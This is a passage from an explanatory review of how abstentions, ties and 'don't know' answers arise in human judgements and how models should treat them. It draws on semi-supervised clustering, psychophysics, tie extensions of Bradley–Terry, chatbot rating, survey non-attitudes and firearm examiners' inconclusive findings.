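The values of 50 and 55 are rough, since each depends on only two reversed answers. But the uniform model clearly gives too little weight to definite answers and too much to "don't know".

Suppose the classifier gives a clip a 60% chance of belonging to group A and a 20% chance each of belonging to B and C, the only other groups. A participant sees the clip in a triplet with one clip from A and one from B, and answers "don't know", which is correct only if the clip belongs to C. The uniform weight raises the chance of C to 74%. A corrected likelihood would use the participants' actual rates and raise it to only 53%, because people often say "don't know" about clips that belong to A or B.

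### Clustering with the human answers

Despite this, DCRC did well with the human answers. Pei and colleagues scored the clusters with the pairwise F-measure, calculated over all pairs of segments. It combines precision (the share of pairs grouped together that belong together) with recall (the share of pairs belonging together that the method grouped together). A perfect clustering scores 1.

| Method | Human answers used | F-measure |
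|---|---|---|
| k-means | None | 0.65 |
| DCRC | None | 0.52 |
| DCRC | 150 triplets | 0.76 |
| DCRC without "don't know" answers | 150 triplets | 0.76 |
| LSML | 150 triplets | 0.64 |
| SSSVaD | 150 triplets | 0.60 |
| sparseLP | 150 triplets | 0.52 |
| ITML | 150 pairs | 0.64 |
| ITML | 225 pairs | 0.63 |
| Xing's method | 150 or 225 pairs | 0.64 |

K-means is a standard method that groups items by their features alone. Every rival method that used human answers scored below it, some slightly and others clearly, so collecting the answers brought these methods no benefit. DCRC gained 0.24 from the answers. Without them, it performed worse than k-means, so its classifier alone does not explain its success.

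DCRC's average improvement over k-means is large but unreliable. The standard deviation of its results was 0.13, compared with 0.02 for k-means, and a result one standard deviation below DCRC's average would be worse than the k-means average.

The rival methods may have suffered because they handle wrong answers badly. For example, LSML learns a measure of distance by minimising the sum of the comparisons' squared residuals (Liu, 2012, *Metric Learning from Relative Comparisons*). Squaring gives the most influence to comparisons that conflict strongly with the learned distances, and these are likely to include wrong answers. ITML nearly matched the version of DCRC without "don't know" answers when the answers were error-free, but it fell far behind with human answers.

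Part of the drop may come from the change of questions or data rather than from human errors. In the error-free tests, ITML received one must-link and one cannot-link from every definite triplet answer. With human answers, it received judgements of random pairs, most of them cannot-links. The dataset also differed, and Pei and colleagues did not report a run with error-free answers on the same 2,601 segments.

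Nguyen, Ibrahim and Fu (2023) later found similar trouble with older methods in *Deep Clustering with Incomplete Noisy Pairwise Annotations*. They paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to judge 8,994 pairs of images, and 23% of the judgements were wrong. K-means, which uses no judgements, put 84% of the images in the right group. PCKMeans, which penalises groupings that contradict the judgements, did no better, and COP-KMeans, which treats the judgements as strict rules, got only 68% right.

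### Why the wrong noise model did little harm

DCRC coped partly because its users' most common mistake on definite triplets was a mild one, answering "don't know". The version of DCRC that discards "don't know" answers lost some evidence to this mistake but gained no false evidence from it. This version received about 42 definite answers from each participant, of which 35 (83%) were correct. If the same number of errors had been uniform, as the model assumes, only about 74% would have been correct, because there would have been more reversals and more definite answers to triplets that had no definite answer. In this respect, the human errors were easier for this version to handle than uniform noise.

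The total error rate can be a poor guide to harm in other settings too. Nguyen and colleagues also tested methods on answers from imperfect image classifiers. C-IDEC, a neural-network method with no special handling of wrong answers, placed 80% of the images correctly when the classifiers got 11% of the pairs wrong. It placed 91% correctly with the workers' answers, which had twice the share of errors. The two sets of pairs may have differed in other ways, but one would expect the opposite result from the error rates alone.

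DCRC also relies on a classifier to group the segments that a participant gave no answers about. A participant's 150 triplets included at most 450 of the 2,601 segments, which left at least 83% to the classifier. The answers only had to steer the classifier towards the right groups.

Finally, allowing for error at all may matter more than describing it accurately. This would fit the earlier finding that e = 0.05 worked better than e = 0 even with perfect answers. *Efficient Group-Penalty k-means for Text Clustering with Noisy LLM-Generated Constraints* (Nie, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that limits the influence of wrong answers without specifying how often they occur. A language model judges which texts belong together, and the program joins linked texts into sets. It adds a penalty when a clustering splits a set, but the penalty has a fixed maximum, however large the set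 is, so one wrong link can do only limited damage. The method had the best average scores on nine datasets, although its answers came from a language model and not from people.

Pei and colleagues found that DCRC was also insensitive to the assumed error rate, e, which is reassuring for anyone who has to guess it. Changing e from 0.05 to 0.2 reduces α from 38 to 8, yet the F-measure with human answers changed by no more than about 0.01. But every value they tried gave "yes", "no" and "don't know" the same weight, so the test does not show how weights that differed by answer would have performed.

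The "don't know" answers give some reason to think that different weights could help. Error-free "don't know" answers improved the clusters substantially, but those from people made almost no difference: DCRC averaged 0.762 with them and 0.764 without them. The excessive weight on "don't know" may have cancelled out the benefit. 150 triplets may also have been too few for 2,601 segments, since this ratio is close to the smallest in the error-free tests.

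Pei and colleagues noted that the errors were not uniform and proposed a more realistic noise model as future work. Running such a model on the same 900 answers would show whether the uniform assumption made DCRC's results worse.

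## What "don't know" means and how a person comes to say it

The bird-song participants answered "don't know" to 56 triplets that had a correct yes or no answer. The recorded answer would be the same whether they saw no difference between the clips or saw one but preferred not to commit themselves. People have at least five reasons for giving this answer, some of which give a learner information about the items and others only about the person.

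### Five reasons for the same answer

Sometimes neither yes nor no is correct. Suppose someone is sorting photographs into dogs, wolves and cats, and has to say whether a husky is closer to a wolf or to a tabby cat. The correct answer is "don't know", because the three animals belong to three different groups. To give that answer, a person has to set aside the husky's obvious resemblance to the wolf, and almost everyone would say the wolf instead.

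Sometimes the items seem equal. If two chatbots both name Paris as the capital of France, a rater can call a tie with complete confidence. A tie is harder to interpret if one reply has a misplaced comma, because the rater may have missed the comma or decided it doesn't matter.

A person may also say "don't know" when an answer exists but they lack the information to find it. Two sanctions records might both name a Khalid Mehmood but leave out his father's name and identity number. The records describe either one man or two, and a reviewer who says "not sure" could answer at once if given the identity numbers.

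Other people have no opinion to report. In the 1950s, interviewers asked Americans whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business. Many had apparently never thought about it, but a large number of them answered anyway.

Finally, people may want to avoid effort or blame. In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) asked participants which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, and let some of them answer "flip a coin". When the only difference was that one patient had three alcoholic drinks a week and the other had four, most participants with this option chose the coin. Participants who had to pick a patient overwhelmingly picked the lighter drinker. Those who chose the coin may have thought the patients equal, or they may have preferred the lighter drinker but not wanted to make the decision themselves or base it on a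 difference of one drink a week.

If choosing the coin only meant that the patients were equal, counting it as half a vote for each would be fair. McElfresh and colleagues tested this in a pilot study with 15 questions. The table shows the total votes for the more popular patient in each question and for the other patient.

| Group | More popular patient | Other patient | Coin |
|---|---|---|---|
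| 62 people with the coin option | 581 | 74 | 275 |
| 60 people without it | 751 | 149 | – |

The more popular patient got 83% of the votes when people had to choose. In the group with the coin, that patient's share is 77% if each coin flip counts as half a vote for each side, and 89% if the coin flips are discarded. To match the 83%, the coin flips would have had to split about 71 to 29 in favour of the more popular patient. Many of the people who chose the coin therefore probably leaned towards that patient too.

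In a larger study, the researchers fitted several rules to each participant's answers. Of the 106 people who used the coin at least once, 29 were best described by the rule "undecided when the patients seem about equally deserving" and 22 by "undecided when both seem highly deserving". Another 30 were best described by a small neural network, which doesn't show why they were undecided. Each fit used only 20 answers, so the classification of any one person is unreliable, but no single rule came close to describing everyone.

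### An interval of indecision

Psychophysics, the study of how physical stimuli relate to what people perceive, has a detailed model of one of these reasons, being unable to see a difference. García Pérez and Alcalá Quintana (2010) introduced it by adding an "indifference zone" to the standard theory of how people compare two stimuli. They extended it in *The Indecision Model of Psychophysical Performance in Dual-Presentation Tasks* (2017). The model has four steps:

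1. Each item makes an impression whose strength varies from one viewing to the next. The strengths follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, around an average that depends on the item.
2. The person compares the two impressions. The perceived difference, D, is the strength of the second minus the strength of the first, and its standard deviation is √2.
3. Two boundaries, δ₁ and δ₂, mark out an interval of indecision. The person judges the first item stronger if D is below δ₁ and the second stronger if D is above δ₂. Anywhere between the boundaries, the person is undecided.
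4. An undecided person says "don't know" if the task allows it. Otherwise the person guesses, and may favour one position.

The full model also allows for slips, such as pressing the wrong key.

The researchers built the model for sensory tasks, but the arithmetic works for any comparison. Suppose a rater compares replies A and B, and B seems half a unit better on average. The boundaries are at −1 and 1, and when forced to guess, the rater picks the first reply 80% of the time.

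| Task | Chooses A | "Don't know" | Chooses B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Don't know" allowed, either order | 14% | 49% | 36% |
| Forced choice, A shown first | 54% | – | 46% |
| Forced choice, B shown first | 24% | – | 76% |

When the rater can abstain, B wins two and a half times as often as A. A researcher who forced a choice and always showed A first would conclude that the rater slightly prefers A, entirely because of guesses.

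If the replies were shown in random order, B's average share would be 61%, so the better reply would come out ahead. But the forced choices still would not show that half the judgements were guesses. A rater who is never undecided, but picks the second reply only if it seems at least 0.56 better than the first, would produce the same 54% and 76% if B's true lead were 0.42. A researcher therefore has to assume either guessing or this preference for the first reply before estimating how much better B is.

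### What the reanalysed data show

This problem affects real experiments. In *Interval bias in 2AFC detection tasks*, García Pérez and Alcalá Quintana (2011) reanalysed published results from tasks in which observers said which of two presentations contained a signal. They found that order effects were "strong and prevalent". A model with a shifted boundary and a model with an interval of indecision and biased guessing fitted the forced choices equally well, but gave meaningfully different estimates of how well people could perceive the signal.

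The 2017 paper fitted the indecision model to seven sets of published data. Three came from tasks with an "undecided" option, three from forced choices and one from a task with the answers "same" and "different". Statistical tests rejected the model for only one observer, in a forced-choice task. Among three observers who tried to detect faint visual patterns, the order of presentation shifted one person's answers one way, shifted a second person's the other way and had no effect on the third.

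In the most telling comparison, two people judged the lengths of vertical and horizontal lines, once with an "undecided" option and once without. Earlier research had established that orientation changes how long a line looks. With the option, the data clearly ruled out a model in which orientation has no effect. Without it, the forced choices could not reveal the illusion, because that model fitted almost as well as the correct one. Assumptions about indecision and guessing could make up for the missing effect.

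This is good evidence for offering the option in sensory experiments. It is weaker evidence for the model's details, since each dataset has only two to four observers and six of the seven came from earlier studies by one or both of the researchers. In the kidney study, however, the undecided votes appeared to lean towards the more popular patient, so forcing a choice may sometimes bring out a weak preference as well as guesses. If undecided people had guessed without regard to the patients, and the order of the patients was random, counting each coin flip as half a vote for each side would have matched the forced choices.

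### Two formulas for ties

Statisticians have extended the Bradley–Terry model to handle ties. The two best-known extensions are by Rao and Kupper (1967) and Davidson (1970). *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) explains the reasoning behind each.

Let d be A's score minus B's. Rao and Kupper assume that a judge whose perception is not sharp enough to detect a small difference will declare a tie. They add a threshold α that a difference must exceed:

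P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + e^−(d − α))

P(B wins) = 1 / (1 + e^(d + α))

The remaining probability is that of a tie. This model is close to the indecision model, but it uses a logistic distribution instead of a normal one, sets the boundaries at equal distances from zero and includes no effect of order.

Davidson starts from a rule about choice. In the Bradley–Terry model, A's chance of winning divided by B's is e^d, and Davidson requires this ratio to stay the same when people can also call a tie. The probability of a tie is proportional to the geometric mean of the two chances of winning, with a parameter ν that sets how common ties are:

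P(A wins) = e^(d/2) / (e^(d/2) + e^(−d/2) + ν)

P(tie) = ν / (e^(d/2) + e^(−d/2) + ν)

In the table below, α is 1.1 and ν is 2, so that equally good items tie half the time under both models. The percentages are for A winning, a tie and B winning, and some rows do not add up to 100 because of rounding.

| A's lead (d) | Rao–Kupper | Davidson |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 / 50 / 25 | 25 / 50 / 25 |
| 1 | 48 / 42 / 11 | 39 / 47 / 14 |
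| 2 | 71 / 25 / 4 | 53 / 39 / 7 |
| 4 | 95 / 5 / 1 | 78 / 21 / 1 |

Ties become rarer in both models as the lead grows, but much faster in Rao and Kupper's. The models also differ in the ratio of A's wins to B's once ties are discarded. When A leads by two points, A wins 7.4 times as often as B under Davidson's model, the same as under Bradley–Terry. Under Rao and Kupper's model, A wins 16.5 times as often, because the threshold removes a larger share of B's wins than of A's.

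*Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) describes Davidson's model as "gated". One step determines whether the person picks a winner, and a separate step determines which item wins. In Rao and Kupper's model, a single perceived difference determines both.

The kidney votes do not show whether Rao and Kupper's model or Davidson's is right. Discarding the coin flips raised the more popular patient's share from 83% to 89%, as Rao and Kupper's model would predict. But people probably chose the coin more often on close questions, and discarding those flips would raise the share under Davidson's model too.

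The choice may matter little to someone who only wants a ranking. If every pair of items is compared equally often, Davidson's model ranks the items in the same order as a league table that gives two points for a win and one for a tie, according to *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (2014).

Both models make ties most likely between equal scores. This can mislead when the scores are for whole chatbots, which is how *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) applies both formulas. Of the votes that *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* examines, 30–40% were draws, but chatbots with similar ratings drew hardly more often than others. Draws were slightly rarer only among the 10% of votes with the largest rating gaps. Whether a vote was a draw depended more on the request. An AI model rated 3,000 requests for difficulty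 and subjectivity, and draws were 37% more likely on those it rated very easy and 35% more likely on those it rated highly objective.

The likely explanation is that even a weak chatbot can answer an easy question correctly, so its reply can be as good as a stronger chatbot's. This finding is compatible with both tie models as descriptions of replies, but it counts against reading a draw as a sign that two chatbots are equally good. When the researchers stopped adjusting the ratings after draws, the ratings predicted later votes, including draws, slightly better.

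### When similarity is misleading

Kim and Ghosh (2017), in *Semi-Supervised Active Clustering with Weak Oracles*, study whether an algorithm can still find the groups when the oracle, asked whether two items belong to the same group, sometimes answers "not sure". In their models, a "same" or "different" answer is always right.

In the simplest version, the oracle abstains at random, with at most a fixed probability on any question. This could represent an expert who sometimes runs out of time. When the oracle abstains, the remedy is to compare the new item with other known members of the same group. With 600 items, three groups and a 30% chance of abstaining, their formula requires about six such questions at each step of the search for a group's edge, if the whole procedure is allowed a 5% chance of failure.

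In a more realistic version, abstention depends on the distance between the items in a space where similar items lie close together. The oracle is unsure when two items from different groups are too close, or when two items from the same group are too far apart. Kim and Ghosh illustrate the first case with a husky, which is hard to tell from a wolf. A chihuahua and a Great Dane would illustrate the second.

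*Relaxed Oracles for Semi-Supervised Clustering* (2017), a shorter paper on the same work, gives two definitions of "too close". A "local" oracle answers "don't know" when the distance between two items is small compared with their distances from the centres of their own groups. A "global" oracle answers "don't know" about items from different groups when either is too far from its own group's centre, however far apart the two items are. Both oracles also answer "don't know" when two members of the same group are more than 2ρr apart, where r is the group's radius and ρ is a number between 0 and 1.

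The algorithm overcomes this by choosing better pairs. It estimates the centre of a group from a sample, sorts the other items by their distance from that centre, and looks for the group's edge by repeatedly halving the range where it could lie. Each question compares a candidate with an item near the centre.

Suppose the radius is 10 and ρ is 0.8, so the oracle is unsure about two members of a group if they are more than 16 apart. An item within 6 of the centre is at most 16 from every other member, so the oracle can always confirm that they belong together. If it says "not sure" about this item and a candidate, the candidate must belong to another group, which makes the abstention as useful as a definite answer.

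Kim and Ghosh prove that this method recovers every group with high probability if each group has at least one item close enough to its centre. For the global oracle, that item must be within (2ρ − 1)r of the centre, less a small allowance for error in the estimated centre. The local oracle adds a limit that depends on how easily it confuses neighbouring groups. The proof also requires every outsider to be farther from a group's centre than any member is, by at least a fixed factor. If ρ is 0.5 or less, no item is close enough and the guarantee does not apply.

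The algorithm was tested on artificial data and on images of the handwritten digits 0, 6 and 8, with a program as the oracle. It did better than an earlier algorithm that received a random "same" or "different" whenever the oracle would have been unsure. This shows the benefit of letting such an oracle abstain, but people may not behave like the program.

The main difficulty is that the oracle's doubt depends on the true answer. When two pairs of items are equally far apart, the oracle may say "same" about the pair that belongs together and "not sure" about the pair that does not. A person who judged by similarity alone could not tell these pairs apart and would probably call both "same". The oracle is more like an expert who knows the groups but hesitates when appearances contradict that knowledge. It may be more realistic to expect less expert judges to say "not sure" at intermediate distances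 and to answer wrongly about lookalikes. Judges who abstain at intermediate distances could also abstain more often when one answer is true than when the other is, which is the central problem in studies of firearm examiners.

### Answers from people with no opinion

All these models assume that the person has some view of the items. Converse (1964), in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics*, argued that many survey respondents have none. Answers given without a view came to be known as non-attitudes. His evidence came from asking the same Americans the same political questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960.

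Converse's simplest model has two kinds of people, those with fixed opinions and those who answer at random. Suppose 40% have fixed opinions and the other 60% pick "agree" or "disagree" by chance. Then 70% will repeat their first answer in the second interview, but 30 percentage points of that is luck. Everyone who changes sides must be answering at random, so their second answers should not help predict their third. For the question about power and housing, the results matched this prediction almost perfectly. For the other questions, the fit was close enough to allow only a little real change of opinion.

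*Nonattitudes and American Public Opinion* reanalysed the same interviews and rejected the conclusion that only 20–30% of Americans held true attitudes. It objected mainly that answers can vary over time even when people have an attitude. This could happen under the indecision model, because someone with a weak but steady leaning will sometimes have an impression that falls on the other side of a boundary.

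There are different explanations for why many people with no opinion don't say so. The psychologist Jon Krosnick suggested in 1991 that they want to be cooperative or to avoid appearing ignorant. Andersen, Mayerl and colleagues study this with questions about things that do not exist. They contrast answering by a "mental coin-flip" with trying to work out what the unfamiliar question might mean. The difference matters for noise models because coin flips are random, while people who guess at a meaning may all guess the same one and err in the same direction.

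A "no opinion" option is meant to keep people from inventing opinions, but it can also attract people who have an opinion and would rather not work it out. Krosnick and colleagues (2002), in *The Impact Of "No Opinion" Response Options On Data Quality*, compared these possibilities in nine experiments within three household surveys. The option attracted mainly people with less education and people who put little effort into the survey. People also chose it more often late in the questionnaire and when they answered in secret. If leaving the option out had forced many people to invent opinions, answers should have become less consistent over time, but they did not. The researchers concluded that offering the option may prevent surveys from measuring some real opinions. Later studies have produced mixed results.

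This differs from the advice from psychophysics because the tasks are different. An observer in a sensory experiment has already looked at both stimuli, so pressing "undecided" saves little effort, whereas a survey respondent who chooses "no opinion" can skip the thinking altogether. Rating chatbot replies is probably closer to answering a survey, because most of the work is reading two long replies carefully. For triplets with group labels, however, leaving out the "don't know" option would make many correct answers impossible.

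Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for non-attitudes among people's ratings of chatbot replies. They found 44 cases in which the same person rated an identical exchange more than once and gave scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person rated the same polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. The researchers judged 25 of the 44 cases to be non-attitudes, mainly because the content gave people nothing to have a preference about. They chose the 44 cases because the ratings were inconsistent, so the result does not show how common non-attitudes are. People also rated one reply at a time, and they might be more consistent when comparing two replies side by side.

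### Some people never abstain

People also differ greatly in how readily they abstain. In the larger kidney study, 26 of the 132 participants who had the coin option never used it in 40 questions.

Expertise does not remove these differences. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, asked 15 specialists in Chinese painting to compare pairs of paintings on qualities such as composition and brush technique, either choosing one painting or calling a tie. Each specialist made 3,060 judgements, and their tie rates ranged from 0% to 25.7%, or nearly 800 ties. Chance cannot explain a difference that large, but the paintings could account for some of it, because the specialists worked in three panels that each judged a different set.

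Specialists with higher tie rates agreed less with their panel's consensus. Zhao and colleagues suggest that excessive ties hide real differences in quality. A correlation across 15 people is weak evidence for this, and there are other possible explanations. Someone with unusual taste might find more pairs hard to decide. Ties also give less information about a person's ranking, which could lower the measured agreement even if that person's taste were typical.

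A tie model with one α or ν for everybody cannot represent a panel like this. Zhao and colleagues fitted Davidson's model with a single ν, and it ranked the paintings almost exactly as a version of Elo that counted each tie as half a win did. This suggests that the treatment of ties mattered little there, although neither method gave each specialist a separate tie rate. All five members of a panel judged the same pairs, which helped because a hesitant specialist then affected every painting in much the same way. If each pair had gone to only one specialist, the pairs judged by the most hesitant would have seemed more evenly matched than they were.

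## Abstention that favours one answer: evidence from firearm examiners

A pistol leaves marks on every bullet it fires and every cartridge case it ejects. To find out whether one gun fired two cases, examiners in crime laboratories compare them under a microscope and report an identification (same source), an elimination (different sources) or "inconclusive". These trained experts are making a pairwise judgement with a "don't know" option.

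A difference in calibre or design quickly shows that two bullets or cartridge cases came from different guns. Otherwise the examiner relies on fine marks left by imperfections in the individual gun. Nobody knows the true answer in casework, so researchers test examiners on bullets and cartridge cases from known guns. Examiners make few outright mistakes in these tests, but they often answer "inconclusive", and how often they do so differs greatly between same-gun and different-gun pairs.

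### What 228 examiners answered

For *Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons* (2023), Guyll, Madon and colleagues posted cartridge cases to 228 examiners across the United States. Each examiner made eight comparisons, half with Beretta pistols and half with HiPoints. Each time, they received three cases from one pistol and had to say whether a fourth came from the same pistol. The number of same-source comparisons varied from three to five per person, so nobody could work out the answers by counting.

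| True answer | Identification | Elimination | Inconclusive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same source | 851 | 1 | 59 | 911 |
| Different sources | 5 | 572 | 323 | 900 |

When examiners gave a definite answer, they were right on 99.9% of same-source pairs and 99.1% of different-source pairs. Counting inconclusive answers in the totals lowers these figures to 93.4% and 63.5%. The second figure falls much further because examiners answered "inconclusive" for 35.9% of different-source pairs but only 6.5% of same-source pairs.

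The bird-song participants abstained about equally often whether the correct answer was "yes" or "no", but an imbalance is common among firearm examiners. Guyll and colleagues cite two large earlier studies in which examiners gave no verdict on 34% and 51% of different-source pairs.

### An abstention can be evidence

Chapnick and colleagues (2020) had 76 examiners compare three-dimensional scans of cartridge cases. The examiners answered "inconclusive" to 38 of 491 same-source comparisons (7.7%) and 254 of 693 different-source comparisons (36.7%). An inconclusive answer therefore multiplies the odds that the cartridge cases came from different guns by 4.7, the ratio of the second rate to the first.

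Suppose a detective is 80% sure (odds of 4 to 1) that a suspect's gun fired a cartridge case. An inconclusive report divides these odds by 4.7, which lowers the probability to 46%. A detective who took "inconclusive" to mean "no information" would still be 80% sure. The calculation assumes that examiners treat this pair as they treated the pairs in the study.

The factor can vary greatly with the items compared. Guyll and colleagues put it at 3.2 for Berettas and 55.8 for HiPoints. HiPoints leave many parallel lines, so examiners can nearly always confirm a match. This makes an inconclusive answer stronger evidence that the sources differ. But examiners gave only three inconclusive answers about same-source HiPoint pairs, so the 95% interval for that factor is wide, from 17 to over 1,000.

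Examiners in this study could also say which way an inconclusive comparison leaned. Adding up the published counts for both pistols gives this table:

| Type of inconclusive answer | Same source | Different sources |
|---|---|---|
| Some agreement, too little to identify | 38 | 27 |
| Neither agreement nor disagreement | 19 | 86 |
| Some disagreement, too little to eliminate | 1 | 201 |
| Not specified | 1 | 9 |

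When examiners reported some disagreement, the cases came from different guns 201 times out of 202. That makes this answer about 200 times as likely for a different-source pair as for a same-source pair, so it is roughly as strong evidence for different sources as an identification is for the same source. The exact figure is unreliable because it depends on a single same-source pair, but the answer was clearly far from neutral. Answers reporting some agreement slightly favoured the same source.

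Many laboratories do not record this detail. According to the Bullet Black Box Working Group's *Implications of the Bullet Black Box Study* (2025), 63% of the 49 examiners in a bullet study used a three-answer scale in casework, with only one "inconclusive" option.

Abstentions can also favour "same". Luby and Kadane (2025), in *A Variance Decomposition Approach to Inconclusives in Forensic Black Box Studies*, reanalysed one study of bullets and one of fingerprints. Fingerprint examiners reached no conclusion on 63% of same-finger pairs and 29% of different-finger pairs, so an abstention in that study was evidence for a match. These figures include prints that examiners rejected as unusable, and the choice of prints may explain some of the difference. Even so, a learner needs data on the people and items concerned to tell which answer an abstention favours.

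### Why examiners stop short of an elimination

Some laboratories forbid eliminations based on fine marks alone. Luby and Kadane report that the FBI forbids them unless the examiner has access to a gun of the same make and model. In Guyll and colleagues' study, 18% of the examiners never made an elimination. They identified every same-source pair and answered "inconclusive" to every different-source pair, so their "inconclusive" answers worked as eliminations.

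If these examiners received a typical mix of pairs, they gave about half of the 323 inconclusive answers about different-source pairs. Excluding these examiners, the inconclusive rates would be about 22% for different-source pairs and 8% for same-source pairs, so the others would still have abstained nearly three times as often when the guns differed. Formal rules may not explain all of the 18%. In the bullet study, 18 of the 49 examiners never eliminated bullets from two guns of the same make and model, although their agencies allowed it.

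Examiners might show the same habit if they considered one mistake worse than the other. Guyll and colleagues suggest that some refuse to eliminate because they want to avoid wrongly clearing a gun. But a wrong identification can help convict an innocent person, so fear of serious mistakes should make examiners cautious about identifications too. They may instead think that matching marks are stronger evidence than differing ones. The profession assumes that each gun's marks are unique, so enough agreement justifies an identification, but wear, debris or different ammunition can make one gun leave different marks.

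The bullet study partly supports this caution. Almost all of its false eliminations occurred when one gun had fired two types of ammunition. In the cartridge-case study, which used one type, the caution prevented very few mistakes. If examiners had eliminated all 202 pairs on which they reported some disagreement, only one of those eliminations would have been wrong. The share of different-source pairs correctly eliminated would have risen from 64% to 86%.

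Gary Wells, one of Guyll's co-authors, and Andrew Smith blame the response scale. *Iowa State Researchers Blow Whistle on Forensic Science Method* (Cramer, 2023) describes their reanalysis of the same data, in which 32% of mismatches but only 1% of matches were reported as inconclusive. These figures coincide with the raw rates for the HiPoint, the easier pistol. Smith argues that examiners almost certainly knew that most of these inconclusive comparisons were mismatches. Examiners must judge whether the cartridge cases share a source, and one who sees a clear mismatch may still hesitate because someone could have altered the gun. Smith and Wells propose asking examiners whether the marks match and how closely, with separate questions about alteration and damage.

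The 201 answers in which examiners reported some disagreement support the view that they often saw a difference they did not report as an elimination. These answers don't show that the wording was responsible. Randomly assigning examiners to the old or the new question would test whether it was.

Smith and Wells also suggest that examiners may avoid findings that hurt the police and prosecutors who employ them. *Judging Firearms Evidence* (2024) describes a case in which managers may have influenced a conclusion. After outside experts contradicted their original finding, examiners at the Washington, D.C. crime laboratory re-examined some cartridges and agreed that two guns had fired them. After meeting managers, they reported "inconclusive". One case cannot show how common this is, but it shows that a recorded abstention need not reflect any doubt about the items.

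Hard items explain some abstentions, but not why examiners in the cartridge-case study abstained more often on different-source pairs. The inconclusive rate for same-source pairs rose from 0.7% with HiPoint pistols to 12.4% with the harder Berettas. For different-source pairs, it was already 32% with the HiPoints and rose only to about 40% with the Berettas, an increase that could be due to chance. The effect of the items was clearer in the bullet study, where examiners gave more inconclusive answers for damaged bullets and for bullets from Glock pistols with polygonal rifling, which makes the barrel smoother.

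Luby and Kadane tried to separate the influence of the examiners from that of the pairs they examined. In their statistical model, each examiner has a tendency to reach a conclusion and each pair has a tendency to receive one. They then compared how much the two tendencies vary. For different-source bullets, they attributed 87% of this variation to the examiners, even after excluding those who never eliminated on fine marks, so whether a pair got a verdict depended mostly on who examined it. The examiners' share was 37% for same-source bullets, and only 20% for different-finger prints and 7% for same-finger prints.

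These percentages also depend on how much the researchers' items varied. If all examiners were equally reluctant, that reluctance would not show up as variation between them, so the method could miss part of the bias.

### Does an inconclusive answer count as an error?

The US Supreme Court told judges in 1993 to consider a forensic technique's known or potential error rate, which made the scoring of inconclusive answers a legal question. Studies almost always count them as correct, as *Shining a Light on Forensic Black-Box Studies* (2022) notes. Hofmann and colleagues (2020) set out four options, which give very different error rates for Chapnick and colleagues' data:

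| Treatment of inconclusive answers | Same-source error rate | Different-source error rate | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 0% | 0.68% | 0.34% |
| Counted as correct | 0% | 0.43% | 0.25% |
| Counted as errors | 7.7% | 37% | 25% |
| Counted as eliminations | 7.7% | 0.43% | 3.5% |

Hofmann and colleagues link these options to different purposes. Counting inconclusives as correct follows the profession's rules, under which they are a valid result. Counting them as errors measures how often the whole process fails to give an answer, including when the cause is poor marks from the gun rather than the examiner. For court testimony, they recommend asking how often each reported answer is associated with each true answer.

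Swofford, Lund and colleagues (2024), in *Inconclusive decisions and error rates in forensic science*, object that this last measure depends on the mix of pairs the researchers chose. The same problem affected the columns of the invented photograph table. The factor of 4.7 avoids this problem because it compares rates within the two rows.

Dror and Scurich (2020) argue that "inconclusive" should be scored as an error if the marks contain enough information for a verdict, and as correct if they do not. A panel of experts or the consensus of the participants would decide which pairs contain enough. This would give same-or-different questions a kind of warranted "don't know", which the truth rule for groups does not allow. It would also stop an examiner from getting a perfect score by never giving a verdict.

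Guyll and colleagues reply that the panel might change its mind or be wrong, and that an examiner could be marked down for a true identification because the panel considered the evidence insufficient. Swofford and colleagues add that agreement between experts is not the same as accuracy. A further problem in firearm examination is that a panel whose members all avoided eliminations would approve the abstentions in dispute.

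Swofford and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology say an inconclusive answer is neither correct nor incorrect, because it makes no claim about the source. Separately, they call it appropriate if the examiner followed the method. If the marks met the method's written criteria for an elimination, "inconclusive" would be inappropriate. This distinction is useful but requires detailed criteria, and firearm examiners still rely heavily on personal judgement about how much agreement is enough.

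Their other proposal, which is easier to adopt, is to publish the whole table of true and reported answers. They illustrate the need with two imaginary methods that each give 1% false identifications and 1% false eliminations. One method leaves 10% of same-source pairs and 40% of different-source pairs inconclusive, and the other reverses these percentages. An inconclusive answer therefore multiplies the odds of a different source by 4 under the first method and divides them by 4 under the second, a 16-fold difference that can't be seen from the error rates. With the full table, the scoring dispute is largely irrelevant for a program that learns from the answers, because the program needs only the probability of each answer under each truth.

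Luby and Kadane would count as failures only the share of inconclusive answers that their model attributes to examiners. For different-source bullets, this gives a failure rate of 50.7%, compared with an error rate of 0.8% when inconclusives count as correct. The calculation is debatable because it treats a share of the variation as a share of the answers. If all examiners abstained equally often, the variation between them would be zero, even if many of their abstentions were unnecessary.

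The Bullet Black Box Working Group, made up mainly of firearm examiners and researchers, holds that examiners can disagree about whether evidence is sufficient without anyone having made an error. It also warns against judging examiners by error rates alone. Most participants who made no errors gave fewer correct verdicts and more inconclusive answers than average. The group advises against quoting a single overall rate from the study, because the results varied with the gun, the ammunition, the damage to the bullet and the examiner.

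A similar argument about handwriting examiners involves a smaller difference in error rates. In one study, examiners wrongly attributed 114 of 3,713 pairs of samples to the same writer, or 3.1%. Kukucka (2022), in *On the (mis)calculation of forensic science error rates*, objected that including inconclusives in the total effectively counts them as correct, and that leaving them out raises the rate to 3.6%. Hicklin, Eisenhart and colleagues (2022), in *Reply to Kukucka*, answered that they did not count inconclusives as correct when calculating accuracy, and that they had reported several rates.

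### Examiners who know it is a test

Examiners may abstain more in a study than at work. The Houston Forensic Science Center slips mock cases into its examiners' normal workload, and the examiners sometimes recognise one. A 2025 analysis of these cases by Nicholas Scurich and colleagues, reported in Undark's *Rifling Through the Evidence* (2026), found that examiners were 43.5% more likely to answer "inconclusive" when they realised a case was a test.

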